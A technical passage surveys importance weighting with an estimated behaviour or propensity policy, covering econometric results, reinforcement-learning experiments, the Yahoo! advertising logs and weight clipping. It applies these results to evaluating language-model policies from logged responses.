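where E(Y|X) is the mean outcome under treatment for people with characteristics X. The first part is the estimate with the true score. The rest is the effect of having estimated p. To see where it comes from, suppose p̂ differs slightly from p. Then TY/p̂ is approximately TY/p − TY(p̂ − p)/p². Among people with the same X, TY averages p × E(Y|X), so the correction averages −E(Y|X)(p̂ − p)/p. And p̂ − p is just the average of T − p in that group.

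Over many experiments T averages p, so the extra term averages zero and introduces no bias. Within one experiment, it offsets the chance difference between the share of people treated and p. In the ten-person example, E(Y|X) is 1, and T − p is 0.5 for the six treated people and −0.5 for the four untreated. The extra term averages −0.2, which brings the estimate down from 1.2 to 1.0.

The term lowers the variance by the average of E(Y|X)² × (1 − p)/p, divided by n. The factor (1 − p)/p is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.1, so the reduction is greatest for rare treatments. There is no reduction if E(Y|X) is zero for everyone. Adding 100 to every outcome leaves the treatment effect unchanged but makes the estimate with the true score far noisier. Herren and Hahn calculate exact variances for small samples and find that the true score can give the lower variance over some range of p when both potential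 outcomes average zero. In their example, once either average is far enough from zero, the estimated score has the lower variance at every p.

Knowing p can still be useful. As Hirano and colleagues explain, if p is 0.5, about half of every group should have received the treatment, but an analyst who only divides by 0.5 never compares that with what happened. Herren and Hahn use p in another way, merging groups that have the same p and estimating one score for the merged group. This lowers the variance if the characteristic that separated the groups doesn't predict the outcome. In the twenty-person example, age does predict the outcome, so merging the age groups would bring back the error.

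Knowing p also helps if the economist wants the effect only on people who took the course. The propensity score then determines how much each kind of person counts, in addition to appearing in the denominator. The most precise estimator in Hirano and colleagues uses the true score to set how much people count and the estimated score in the denominator. An analyst computing π/μ̂ is in a similar position, since π is known exactly and only the denominator is estimated.

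### Earlier and later versions of the result

Statisticians had noticed the advantage of estimated scores well before 2003. *When is the estimated propensity score better?* (Su, Mou and colleagues, 2023) credits Paul Rosenbaum with a heuristic argument for it in 1987. Robins, Mark and Newey (1992), in *Estimating Exposure Effects by Modelling the Expectation of Exposure Conditional on Confounders*, gave what they called "a rather general formalization". They assumed that the treatment shifts the outcome by the same amount for everyone and that a logistic regression for the propensity score is correct. Their estimator subtracts the propensity score from T instead of dividing by it, but its large-sample variance is also never higher with a fitted score than with the true one.

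Robins and colleagues applied the method to 2,713 male current and former smokers to estimate the effect of current smoking on the volume of air a man can breathe out in one second. They compared four propensity models. The true score is unknown in such data, so the last column gives the variance that would result if each fitted model were known to be the true one.

| Characteristics in the propensity model | Estimated effect (litres) | Variance with estimated score (×10⁻⁴) | Variance with known score (×10⁻⁴) |
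|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.058 | 9.49 | 159.0 |
| Chronic cough | +0.043 | 9.36 | 167.0 |
| Lifetime packs smoked | +0.052 | 7.45 | 157.9 |
| All 22 | −0.113 | 8.82 | 332.6 |

With all 22 characteristics, estimating the score cuts the variance by a factor of 38. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.170 to −0.056 litres. With a known score it would run from about −0.47 to +0.24, and the study could not have shown that smoking does any harm. The reduction in variance is probably so large because every man's reading is well above zero.

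*Importance Sampling Via the Estimated Sampler* (Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi, 2007) gives the version of this result closest to importance weighting over text. An analyst computes an integral by drawing random points from a distribution that is known exactly. Even so, fitting a parametric family to those points by maximum likelihood and dividing by the fitted probabilities gives a lower large-sample variance than dividing by the true ones, and under some conditions reduces that variance to zero.

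The three-response example from the first section, with its true value of 0.70, is such a case. With 1,000 logged responses, using the true μ in the weights gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.056. If the analyst instead uses the observed frequencies as μ̂, a response that occurs k times contributes k/n × π(y)/(k/n) × r(y) = π(y)r(y), whatever k is. The estimate is then exactly 0.70, as long as every response occurs at least once.

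### How much data the result needs

Besides unconfoundedness, the theorem in Hirano and colleagues has four main conditions. The logistic regression must be able to approximate the true score ever more closely as it gains terms. The score must be very smooth, with at least 7r continuous derivatives for r characteristics. Overlap must be strict, with p staying above some fixed positive number and below some fixed number less than 1. The number of terms must grow more slowly than n^(1/9), which, taken literally, allows fewer than five terms for a million people.

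Su and colleagues show that far more terms are possible if the score really follows a logistic regression on d characteristics. The estimated score then keeps its advantage when n is large compared with d², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The d² comes from a bias that is usually ignored in large-sample theory, and part of that bias comes from dividing by p̂. If p is 0.2 and p̂ is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25, then 1/p̂ averages 5.33 instead of 5. Each fitted coefficient adds noise to p̂, so the bias in the estimated treatment effect grows in proportion to d/n. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so the two are similar in size when d is around √n, which is about 100 characteristics for 10,000 people.

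Their bias correction estimates this bias from the same data and subtracts it. With the correction, n only needs to be large compared with d^(3/2), so the limit for 10,000 people rises to about 460 characteristics. In simulations with 1,000 people, the true, estimated and corrected scores performed about equally well up to roughly 60 characteristics. Beyond that, the estimated score had a larger bias than the true one. The correction reduced the bias and the mean squared error, but the true score still did better.

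Su and colleagues also show that the amount of variance removed by fitting the propensity model depends on how well the characteristics in the model predict the outcome (strictly, the outcome divided by the propensity score), because the model can correct only for imbalances in those characteristics. Herren and Hahn call an estimated score that includes such predictors "a direct regression adjustment in disguise". An analyst who can predict outcomes could therefore get much of the same benefit by modelling them directly.

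### Sampling error and misspecification

All these results assume that the propensity model is correct apart from sampling error. Sampling error can help because it mirrors the chance imbalance in the data and so can cancel some of it. The error from misspecification persists even in large samples and is unrelated to that imbalance, so it doesn't have this benefit.

The smoking table shows that a small variance can be misleading. If the model with all 22 characteristics is right, smoking reduces lung function by 0.113 litres. The model with lifetime packs alone has the lowest variance of the four, but its estimate implies that smoking improves lung function.

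Even a small misspecification matters. In a simulation by Su and colleagues, the fitted logistic regression omitted a constant of −0.1, so it gave the average person a score of 0.5 instead of the true 0.475. Both the ordinary and the corrected estimator had large biases, whether there were few characteristics or many, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Su and colleagues argue that, in general, if the average KL divergence between the true score and the best available model is Δ², the lasting bias is of order Δ. A model that looks close by this measure can therefore do more harm than expected, since a divergence of 0.0001 corresponds to a bias of order 0.01.

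Das, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 200 people, with nine characteristics and a true effect of 2. A correct logistic regression gave average estimates of 2.08 when the characteristics were weakly correlated and 2.01 when they were strongly correlated. Leaving out two characteristics that influenced both treatment and outcome, and adding two unnecessary interaction terms, lowered these averages to 1.54 and 1.36. They report that biases were generally smaller with 1,000 people, but a larger sample cannot correct for the omitted characteristics.

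A flexible model doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave an average estimate of 2.68 when it used all the right characteristics and correlation was weak. Das and colleagues attribute this to scores near 0 and 1, which make the weights unstable. However, the forest's estimates varied only half as much as those from the correct logistic regression, so overfitting seems a likelier cause. A forest that fits the treatment assignments almost perfectly gives treated people scores close to 1, so their weights do little to correct the imbalance.

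### A fine-tuned language model as μ̂

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on logged responses and uses it as μ̂. The prompt corresponds to X, and the response corresponds to the treatment if we count its whole sequence of token choices as one decision. *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments* (2018) extends the efficiency result from two treatments to any fixed number, but the number of possible responses is enormous.

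Unconfoundedness is the easiest condition to meet. Generation software picks tokens using random numbers that are unrelated to how a judge would rate any given response. The condition therefore holds if the dataset records the model's full input, including any hidden instructions.

Strict overlap is harder to satisfy, since the equivalent condition for text is that π/μ stays below a fixed limit. That is plausible early in training, when the target policy still resembles the model that generated the data. But if π later gives each token of a 300-token response a probability 2% higher than μ does, the weight for that response is about 380.

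Language models have far more parameters than these limits allow. For a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, the rule of Su and colleagues would allow about 500 fitted parameters, or 4,000 with the bias correction, while a small open model has billions. The comparison is rough because the rule applies to logistic regression with a yes-or-no treatment, and early stopping makes a network less flexible than its parameter count suggests. But early stopping also weakens the variance argument, which relies on a full maximum-likelihood fit. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) points out that a fitted score that doesn't cancel the imbalance exactly has much the same problem as the true score.

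Fitting the model without restraint would be worse. In a large dataset of long responses, nearly every response occurs only once. If a model memorised the n responses logged for a single prompt, it would give each a probability of 1/n, and the weighted estimate would become the sum of π(y)r(y) over only those responses. For long texts that sum is close to zero, however good the policy is. The same calculation gave the exact answer with three possible responses because the data contained all of them.

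Many developers use an existing SFT model as μ̂ instead of fitting μ̂ to the logged responses. The SFT model's errors are then unrelated to the sampling noise in the preference data, so they can bias the estimate without reducing its variance.

The clearest case in which the model class contains μ is when the responses came from an open model with known sampling settings, and the developer can then compute μ directly. The econometric result could still help. When the true score is known, Hirano and colleagues suggest making it the leading term of the regression and letting the other terms correct it. A developer could likewise keep the sampler's own probabilities and fit a few adjustments to the logged responses. One adjustment, which needs one parameter instead of billions, might multiply μ(y) by exp(a × length of y), rescaled to sum to one, with a chosen by maximum likelihood. If the sampler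 happened to produce unusually long responses, and the judge scores longer responses higher, this would remove that chance error from the estimate, as the age-specific scores did for the twenty people.

When the responses come from GPT-4o or from a pool of 17 models, the class of policies a smaller model can represent almost certainly doesn't contain μ, so the main error is the lasting bias described in the first section.

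## Estimating the behaviour policy from sequences of actions

The econometric results concern a single decision, but a language model makes a new decision at every token. The importance weight of a response with H tokens is a product of H ratios:

w(y) = product over all tokens of π(token | text so far) / μ(token | text so far).

Fitting μ̂ to the logged responses can still cancel sampling noise in this setting. But errors in μ̂ multiply across the tokens of a response, and a μ̂ that fits the data too closely no longer corrects for the behaviour policy producing some responses more often than others.

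Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a robot or a game-playing program takes many actions before anyone knows how well it did. Researchers call the whole sequence a trajectory, and they call the information available before each action the state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. If the behaviour policy is unknown, the usual advice, for example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to estimate it from the dataset and put the estimate in the denominator.

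### Regression importance sampling

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, recommend estimating the behaviour policy μ even when it is known. Their method, regression importance sampling, fits μ̂ by maximum likelihood to a set of trajectories and then uses μ̂ to weight the same trajectories. With text, the fitting step would be supervised fine-tuning on all the logged responses.

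Suppose a prompt has four possible responses of two tokens each, aa, ab, ba and bb, and under the behaviour policy μ each token is equally likely to be a or b. The reward is 1 for aa and 0 for the others. The target policy is the same as μ, so its true value is 0.25. Ten logged responses contain aa four times, ab once, ba twice and bb three times. With the true μ, every weight is 1 and the estimate is 0.4.

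We now estimate μ by counting. The first token is a in five responses and the second is a in six. If μ̂ ignores the first token when predicting the second, it gives aa a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the estimate falls to 0.4 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.33. If μ̂ uses the first token, it gives aa a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because four of the five responses that start with a continue with a. This matches the frequency of aa in the data, and the estimate is 0.4 × 0.25/0.4 = 0.25. The first token had no influence on the second, just as age had no influence on treatment in the twenty-person example, but including it in μ̂ removed the remaining error.

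The result is exact because all four responses occur in the data and each token choice determines the next state. In a game with random events, counting actions cannot correct for an unusual run of events. Hanna and colleagues prove that their estimator is consistent if the model class contains μ, though biased in finite samples. The theorem of Henmi and colleagues implies that, under the same condition, its large-sample variance is no higher than with the true μ.

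### Experiments in simulated tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared estimated and true denominators in five simulated tasks. In each, they knew the true behaviour policy.

| Task | How they fitted μ̂ | Trials | Mean squared error compared with using the true μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Counts | 100 | Lower |
| SinglePath | Counts | 200 | Lower if μ̂ uses only the current state; with a longer history, higher in small samples and lower in large ones |
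| Linear system | Least squares | 200 | Lower, but similar if the weights are divided by their sum |
| Hopper | Neural network | 200 | Lower |
| HalfCheetah | Neural network | 200 | Slightly lower, not statistically significant |

Gridworld is a board of 16 squares on which a program looks for a square worth 100 points. The researchers also fitted μ̂ here to trajectories separate from those in the estimate. The error was large with few trajectories, and with more data it approached that of the true μ but did not fall below it. Part of the early error may come from actions missing from the separate data, which forced the researchers to smooth the counts. Fitting μ̂ to both sets together also gave a large error at first, but the error then fell faster than with the true μ. Only fitting μ̂ to exactly the trajectories in the estimate gave a smaller error than the true μ at every sample size.

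The order was much the same in the linear system, where a point moves towards a goal for 20 steps. The same-data fit had the lowest error, followed by the fit to the combined data. The error of a separate fit fell to that of the true μ only as the data grew. As in the econometric case, errors from a separate fit cannot cancel the sampling noise.

SinglePath shows that a μ̂ that uses a long history needs more data. The program makes five choices between two actions and earns a point each time it picks the first. The behaviour policy picks that action 60% of the time and the target policy 40%. With small and medium amounts of data, only the μ̂ that ignored history gave a lower error than the true μ. With enough data, the μ̂ that used the full history reached an error of about 10⁻³¹, which is zero apart from rounding. The estimate can be exact, even though the program's moves sometimes fail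 at random, because the score depends only on the actions chosen.

Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated robots. The two policies came from different stages of the same training run. The researchers fitted networks with zero to three hidden layers to 400 trajectories and used 80 others for validation, to measure how well each network predicted actions it had not seen. In Hopper, the network with two hidden layers had the lowest validation loss, but the network with one hidden layer gave a value estimate with about 25% lower mean squared error.

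They then recorded the value estimate every 25 steps while fitting μ̂. Early on, μ̂ gives the observed actions too little probability, so the weights and the estimate are too large. As the fit improves, the weights shrink, and eventually the estimate becomes too small. The error was lowest between these two stages, but not at the step with the lowest validation loss in either robot task. In Hopper, stopping at the lowest validation loss still gave a smaller error than using the true μ. Hanna and colleagues had not found a better stopping rule.

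### The outcome model inside the estimated denominator

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain these results by showing that an estimated denominator brings in an outcome model, a prediction of the reward, without anyone fitting one. Take a single decision and let μ̂(a) be the observed frequency of action a. The weighted average of the rewards R is then equal to the average over the data of

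Σ π(a) r̂(a) + [π(A)/μ̂(A)] × [R − r̂(A)],

where A is the logged action and r̂(a) is the average reward observed for action a. The first term predicts the value of π from these averages. The second adds back the prediction errors with importance weights, and with simple counts these errors cancel exactly within each action. This is the form of a doubly robust estimator. With the true μ in the denominator, the weights multiply the full reward R instead of only the prediction error.

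Their lemma for this setting compares three denominators when neither policy uses the context, which is the information available before the decision. In large samples, the mean squared error is lowest with frequencies counted separately for each context, higher with overall frequencies, and highest with the true μ. The first two errors are equal only if the context doesn't affect the reward, and the last two are equal only if every action has an average reward of zero.

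Zhou and colleagues illustrate the lemma with two actions and two equally likely contexts. The behaviour policy picks action 1 with probability 0.3, and the target policy picks it with probability 0.4. Action 1 adds 10 to the reward, while the context changes it by only 0.2. If the rewards have no other noise, their formulas give a variance of 37.9/n with the true μ, 0.0105/n with μ estimated from overall action frequencies, and 0.0100/n with μ estimated from action frequencies in each context. Using overall frequencies achieves nearly all of the reduction. Including the context adds little because it hardly predicts the reward, which agrees with what Su and colleagues found for propensity scores.

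For sequences, the argument uses the score, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters of μ̂. In large samples, fitting μ̂ removes the part of each weighted reward that a linear regression on the score could predict. A longer history adds parameters, which give this regression more predictors, so the variance falls or stays the same.

The bias has an upper bound proportional to

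(k + 1) × C^H / (n × ε²),

where k is the number of earlier steps that μ̂ uses, C is the largest possible ratio of π to μ̂ at one step, and ε is the smallest probability that μ̂ may give any action. The bound shrinks as n grows, but it grows exponentially with the length H. For text it is very weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ε cannot exceed 0.00001, so 1/ε² is at least 10 billion, and with C at 1.02 a 500-token response adds another factor of about 20,000. The real bias may be far smaller.

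The effect of a longer history depends on the estimator:

| Estimator | Bias in small samples | Variance in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: one weight for the total reward | Rises | Falls |
| Sequential: each reward weighted only by the ratios up to that step | Rises | Falls |
| Doubly robust, wrong outcome model | Rises | Falls |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | Rises | Unchanged |
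| Marginalised: weights based on how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there | Rises | Rises |

A correct outcome model already removes any error that a longer history could remove. A longer history makes the marginalised estimator worse because this estimator's advantage comes from ignoring how the program reached a state, and the history brings that information back. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 simulations in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, to test the sequential estimator, the marginalised estimator, and the doubly robust estimator with a wrong outcome model. A longer history lowered the error of the sequential and doubly robust estimators in large samples and raised the error of the marginalised estimator.

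For text, most of these choices disappear. If a judge scores only the complete response, the sequential and ordinary estimators are identical. The marginalised weight is also the same, because there is only one way to reach a given piece of text. A language model always conditions on everything written so far, so using one as μ̂ means using the longest possible history. In SinglePath, the longest history did best with plentiful data and badly with little.

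### How errors grow with length

These guarantees require a model class that contains μ or approximates it more closely as the data grow. Zhou and colleagues allow an approximation error if it shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Hanna and colleagues leave open the case of a misspecified μ̂, such as a small model fitted to GPT-4o's responses.

Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, bound the damage for a μ̂ fitted to separate data. If rewards are never negative and μ̂ is wrong by at most a fraction δ at every step, then the bias is at most

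V × max{(1/(1 − δ))^H − 1, 1 − (1/(1 + δ))^H},

where V is the true value. With δ = 0.01 and 500 tokens, the average estimate could be anywhere from 0.7% of the true value to 152 times the true value.

They also show that exponential growth can occur, using a binary tree in which each step goes left or right and only the path that always goes left earns a reward, of 1. The behaviour policy picks each direction with probability 1/2. The target policy always goes left, so its value is 1. If μ̂ gives each step on this path a probability of (1 − δ)/2 instead of 1/2, the average estimate is (1 − δ)^(−H). Only one path leads to each node, so the tree also describes text with a vocabulary of two tokens.

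With δ = 0.1 and 10 steps, the average estimate is 2.87. The rewarded path occurs about once in 1,024 trajectories, so a dataset of 100,000 trajectories would show this bias clearly. At 500 steps, the path would never appear in any real dataset, so the estimate would be zero. The exponential bias matters in practice when π stays close enough to μ for the data to contain the responses that π favours.

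An error with the same sign at every token adds up in proportion to the response's length. If μ̂ understates each token's log-probability by 0.01, it understates the log-probability of a 500-token response by 5, which makes the weight too large by a factor of exp(5) ≈ 148. Overstating each token's log-probability by 0.01 makes the weight too small by the same factor.

Errors of random sign mostly cancel. If each error is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, independently of the others, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √500 ≈ 0.22. Most weights are then within about 25% of the correct value, and the average weight is only 2.5% too large. If each error is instead +0.1 or −0.1, the standard deviation of the sum is 2.2 and the average weight is about 12 times too large, because the overstated weights raise the average by more than the understated ones lower it.

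The signs are never completely random, though. Because token probabilities sum to one, any μ̂ that differs from μ gives text sampled from μ too low a log-probability on average. The average shortfall is the KL divergence KL(μ‖μ̂). If a fine-tuned μ̂ has a loss 0.01 per token above the lowest possible, the average shortfall over 500 tokens is 5. If the target policy equals μ, the correct weights are all 1, but the weights computed with this μ̂ would average at least e⁵ ≈ 148.

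Wrong sampling settings can easily cause a larger shortfall. If the three possible tokens at a position have raw probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, assuming a temperature of 1 when the sampler used 0.7 gives an average shortfall of 0.014. Over 500 such positions, the typical weight would be too large by a factor of about 1,300.

Errors in the estimated behaviour policy can also badly distort value estimates for short sequences. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) simulated a program that makes 15 moves across a map, with five possible moves at each step. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated action probabilities changed the value estimate by more than 50%, even with the weights divided by their sum.

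The same researchers estimated how doctors choose among 25 combinations of drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A neural network often gave one treatment far too much probability. A nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar patients and counts their treatments, seemed more accurate, but the benchmark for accuracy also used nearest neighbours. Comparing value estimates avoids this problem. Estimates based on the neural network had a mean squared error of 4.04 when the researchers split the patients at random and 4.65 when they split them partly by treatment, while those based on the nearest-neighbour model had errors of 2.48 and 2.04. Adding an outcome model made the two almost equal, at 2.02 and 2.04 for the random split and 3.90 for both with the other split, because the outcome model then largely determined the estimate.

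### One or two logged responses per prompt

Preference datasets often have just two responses to each prompt, and some other datasets have one. A μ̂ that memorises them gives each a probability of 1/2 or 1, so the denominator is a constant and the weight no longer corrects for how often μ produces a response. (Some methods for responses from an unknown model assume a constant denominator from the start.)

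The size of the error depends on how many responses each prompt has. Suppose there are many prompts like the three-response example, with μ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), π = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. For each prompt, μ̂ is the observed frequency among its n logged responses. A response that appears at least once contributes π(y)r(y), and one that doesn't appear contributes nothing, so the estimate averages

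Σ π(y) r(y) × [1 − (1 − μ(y))ⁿ].

| Logged responses per prompt | Average estimate (true value 0.70) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.70 |

Adding prompts doesn't help if each still has only one or two responses. With the true μ, the estimate would average 0.70 even with one response per prompt.

In training, the constant denominator can reverse the ranking of two responses. With one response per prompt, each response effectively has the reward μ(y)r(y), which is 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. Training therefore favours B over C, although C's true reward is twice B's, because μ produced B four times as often.

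For short responses, this problem shows up in the average weight, which should be 1 but is 0.24 in the example with one response per prompt. The check is less useful for long responses, because even correct weights are mostly close to zero, with a few very large ones that a dataset of ordinary size may not contain. An average far below 1 could then come from either memorisation or a target policy that has moved away from μ.

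In practice, fine-tuning usually stops well before complete memorisation, and a language model shares its parameters across prompts, so it can learn from other prompts what kinds of response μ tends to produce. The Hopper results suggest that the weights would be too large early in fitting and too small later. None of these experiments used text, so the best stopping point for a language model is unknown.

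Fitting μ̂ on one set of prompts and weighting the responses to another prevents memorisation, but loses the cancellation that made same-data fitting better in Gridworld. With one or two responses per prompt, a large network could reliably measure little of the imbalance that arises by chance within each prompt, so separate data are probably the safer choice. A developer could recover some of the cancellation by fitting the network on separate prompts and then using the responses in the estimate to adjust only a few parameters, such as the length correction described for the econometric case.

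## Advertising logs with an unknown logging policy: clipping the weights

If a wrong μ̂ produces a very large importance weight, an analyst can clip the weights, replacing every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) combines clipping with an estimated behaviour policy to learn from advertising logs, and bounds the remaining error. Clipping also introduces bias, which can offset the error in μ̂ or add to it.

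### A policy that nobody recorded

An advertising system receives a web page x, shows an ad a, and logs whether the visitor clicked. Many such systems choose without randomness, always showing the ad with the highest current score. The probability of showing a given ad at a given moment is then 0 or 1, which is useless as the denominator of an importance weight. Strehl and colleagues instead estimate how often each ad appeared over the whole logging period. If a page carried one ad all Monday and another all Tuesday, with equal traffic, μ is one half for each. They prove that this works as if a single random policy had chosen every ad, provided that visitors don't change over time and the system doesn't adapt to the logged clicks. The mixture of 17 models behind UltraFeedback has the same form, with models in place of days.

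For a new policy h that picks one ad h(x) for each page, the estimate is the average over the log of

r × 1[h(x) = a] / max{μ̂(a | x), τ}.

The bracket equals 1 if h would have shown the logged ad and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is the minimum value used for the estimated probability. Since h gives its chosen ad a probability of 1, this minimum caps the weight at 1/τ. With τ = 0.05, no weight exceeds 20.

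Methods for text cap the ratio π/μ̂ rather than put a floor on μ̂, because the probability of a 300-token response is far below any ordinary floor. A floor would therefore replace every denominator with the same constant.

### The error bound

For each page, take the largest error in μ̂ for any ad, and let ε be the root mean square of these errors over pages. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and μ gives the ad that h chooses a probability of at least τ on every page, then

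|average estimate − V| ≤ ε/τ.

In the three-response example, μ is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and μ̂ is (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), so ε is 0.05. A policy that always gives response C has a true value of 1. With τ = 0.05, the estimate tends to 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the error is 1, which equals the bound. With τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.5, but the estimate happens to be correct. Strehl and colleagues use a similar example to show that the dependence on 1/τ is unavoidable.

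If τ is 0.2, μ(C) is below the floor, so the bound no longer applies and the estimate falls to 0.5. The estimate can only be too low here, because the denominator is larger than μ. Strehl and colleagues conclude that their method never drastically overestimates a policy's value, but that also requires ε to be small compared with τ. If μ̂ is poor, the estimate can still be too high by a factor of up to μ/τ, even with the floor.

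Their main theorem covers choosing a policy. Suppose an analyst picks the policy with the highest estimate from a set of K candidates, using n logged events. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true value falls short of the best well-supported candidate's by at most

(2/τ) × [ε + √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n))].

A candidate is well supported if the ad it chooses has a probability above τ under μ on every page. More data shrink the square root, but not ε if μ̂ is misspecified. The guarantee is also weak in practice. With a million candidates, 35 million events, τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, even if μ̂ is perfect, the bound is 0.02, about the click rate in the advertising data.

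### The advertising experiment

The data came from Yahoo! and covered about a month, with 880,000 ads and 3.4 million web pages. Strehl and colleagues trained on 35 million events and tested on 19 million later ones. They estimated μ̂(a | x) as the share of page x's events in which ad a appeared, counting the training and test data together.

Counting ad frequencies in only the training data would miss ads that appeared later. Counting only the test data would favour new policies on rare pages, because if a page showed a single ad, any policy restricted to observed ads has to choose it. Counting both favours the existing system instead. Suppose one ad ran on the training day and another on the test day. The second ad's combined frequency is one half, although it was certain to appear on the test day, so the existing system is estimated at twice its true value. A policy that always picks the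 first ad is estimated at zero, even if that ad is better.

The floor does not protect against memorised frequencies. The log has about 16 events per page on average, and an ad that appeared on a page with 20 or fewer events has an estimated frequency of at least 1/20. A floor of 0.05 leaves that estimate unchanged. If the ad appeared there by chance, its μ̂ is too large and its weight too small, as with prompts with only one or two logged responses.

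Strehl and colleagues trained a model of click probability with the same floored weights. Their learned policy used this model to choose, for each page, the ad with the highest predicted click rate among those that had appeared there. They compared it with a random choice among the same ads and with a naive policy that could choose any ad.

| Policy | Floor τ | Estimated click rate | 95% interval |
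|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.01 | 0.0193 | 0.0187 to 0.0206 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.0154 | 0.0149 to 0.0166 |
| Learned | 0.05 | 0.0132 | 0.0129 to 0.0137 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.0111 | 0.0109 to 0.0116 |
| Naive | 0.05 | 0 | 0 to 0.0071 |

The learned policy beats the random one at both floors. The naive policy scored zero on a smaller test of 8,373 clicked events, and the researchers confirmed that its choices were implausible.

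The random policy doesn't depend on the floor τ, so its true click rate is the same in both rows, but its estimate drops from 0.0154 to 0.0111 when τ rises from 0.01 to 0.05. This drop is larger than the gap between the learned and random policies at either floor. The intervals for the random policy's two estimates don't overlap, because they measure only the sampling error around the clipped value. The existing system's click rate was 0.0213, higher than every estimate, but the estimates are biased downward, so this doesn't show that the existing system was better.

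### A test against random logs

Strehl and colleagues couldn't measure the error of each estimate on the advertising data, but the conference version of their paper adds an experiment where they could. For two weeks in 2009, Yahoo! chose the main news article on its front page at random from a pool of about 20 and logged 64.7 million events. Because each article in the pool had the same known probability of being chosen, these logs can be used to estimate the value of any policy accurately.

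The researchers then ran a learning algorithm over the random log and kept only the events where its choice matched the logged article. This gave them a non-random log with an unknown μ. They fitted μ̂ by regression, separately for each period in which the pool stayed the same, and evaluated a policy that always shows the article with the highest overall click rate.

The estimates were reasonably accurate over a wide range of τ. Large values of τ made them too low. Extremely small values made them too high, because errors in μ̂ raise the average of 1/μ̂, as in the econometric case. Here the floor's downward bias offset the upward bias from estimating μ. Assuming a uniform μ̂ gave an estimated click rate 2.4 times that of a random policy, when the true figure was between 1.3 and 1.7. The algorithm adapted to earlier clicks, which the theory assumes does not happen, but this did no visible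 harm.

### Clipping, dropping and self-normalising

Statisticians had studied clipping for weights that are correct but highly variable. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) replaces each weight w with min(w, M), where the cap M grows with the sample size n. The estimate is consistent if M grows without limit but more slowly than n, and Ionides recommends M = √n as a general choice. The best cap is higher when the weights are more extreme, because more of the true value then comes from the largest weights. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) applied this kind of clipping to learning policies from logged data.

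Economists more often drop the observation. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, suggest discarding everyone with an estimated propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9. This approximates a variance-minimising rule, which keeps a person with score p only if 1/(p(1 − p)) is at most twice its average among the people kept. The rule doesn't use the outcomes, so an analyst can't tune it to get a preferred result.

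Dropping people changes the population and therefore the quantity the study estimates. The working-paper version, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), applies the rule to a well-known dataset on a job-training programme and discards 2,363 of 2,675 people. The variance falls by a factor of 160,000, but the estimate applies only to the remaining 312. Crump and colleagues recommend reporting such an estimate alongside the one for the full population.

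The equivalent for text is to drop prompts where π is too far from μ̂ and report the value on the remaining prompts. If the analyst drops individual responses instead, the estimate treats their rewards as zero. Without C, the weighted estimate in the three-response example tends to 0.09. The analyst could also rescale π to cover only A and B, but the rescaled policy is a different policy, with a true value of 0.25 instead of 0.70.

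Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, drop observations with small scores but still aim at the original population. The estimate then lacks the contribution of the people dropped. For a small cutoff b, the bias is roughly

−(average outcome of treated people with scores near zero) × (share of people with scores below b).

The cutoff b is chosen to minimise the mean squared error. Suppose the share of people with scores below b is √b and every outcome is 1. For 1,000 people, the formula gives a cutoff of 0.0063, which drops about 8% of them. The bias is then −0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.10. An ordinary confidence interval ignores the bias, so its centre is on average 0.08 too low.

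Ma and Wang estimate the missing part by regressing the outcome on the score among treated people with small scores, then using the predictions for the people they dropped. They compute confidence intervals by repeating the calculation on smaller subsamples. They estimated the effect of the same job-training programme on participants' earnings, using data with a different comparison group. Their formula dropped only five of 1,157 non-participants. Over a range of cutoffs, the corrected estimates stayed close to the $1,794 that a randomised experiment had found. The correction uses an outcome model only for the dropped people, whereas doubly robust estimators use one for every observation.

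Self-normalising keeps every observation and divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights. This gives a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest reward. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) notes that when the weights are correct, this reduces the variance but adds a bias that vanishes in large samples. When the weights are wrong, some bias remains, unless μ̂ is wrong by the same factor for every response that matters, in which case the factor cancels. In the three-response example the error is mostly on C, so the self-normalised limit of 0.82 is still too high.

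Self-normalising can also make a good estimate worse. With μ̂ = (0.25, 0.65, 0.1), the main overweighted response is A, whose reward is zero. The plain estimate converges to 0.66, close to the true 0.70, but the average weight is 1.12, so self-normalising lowers the limit to 0.59.

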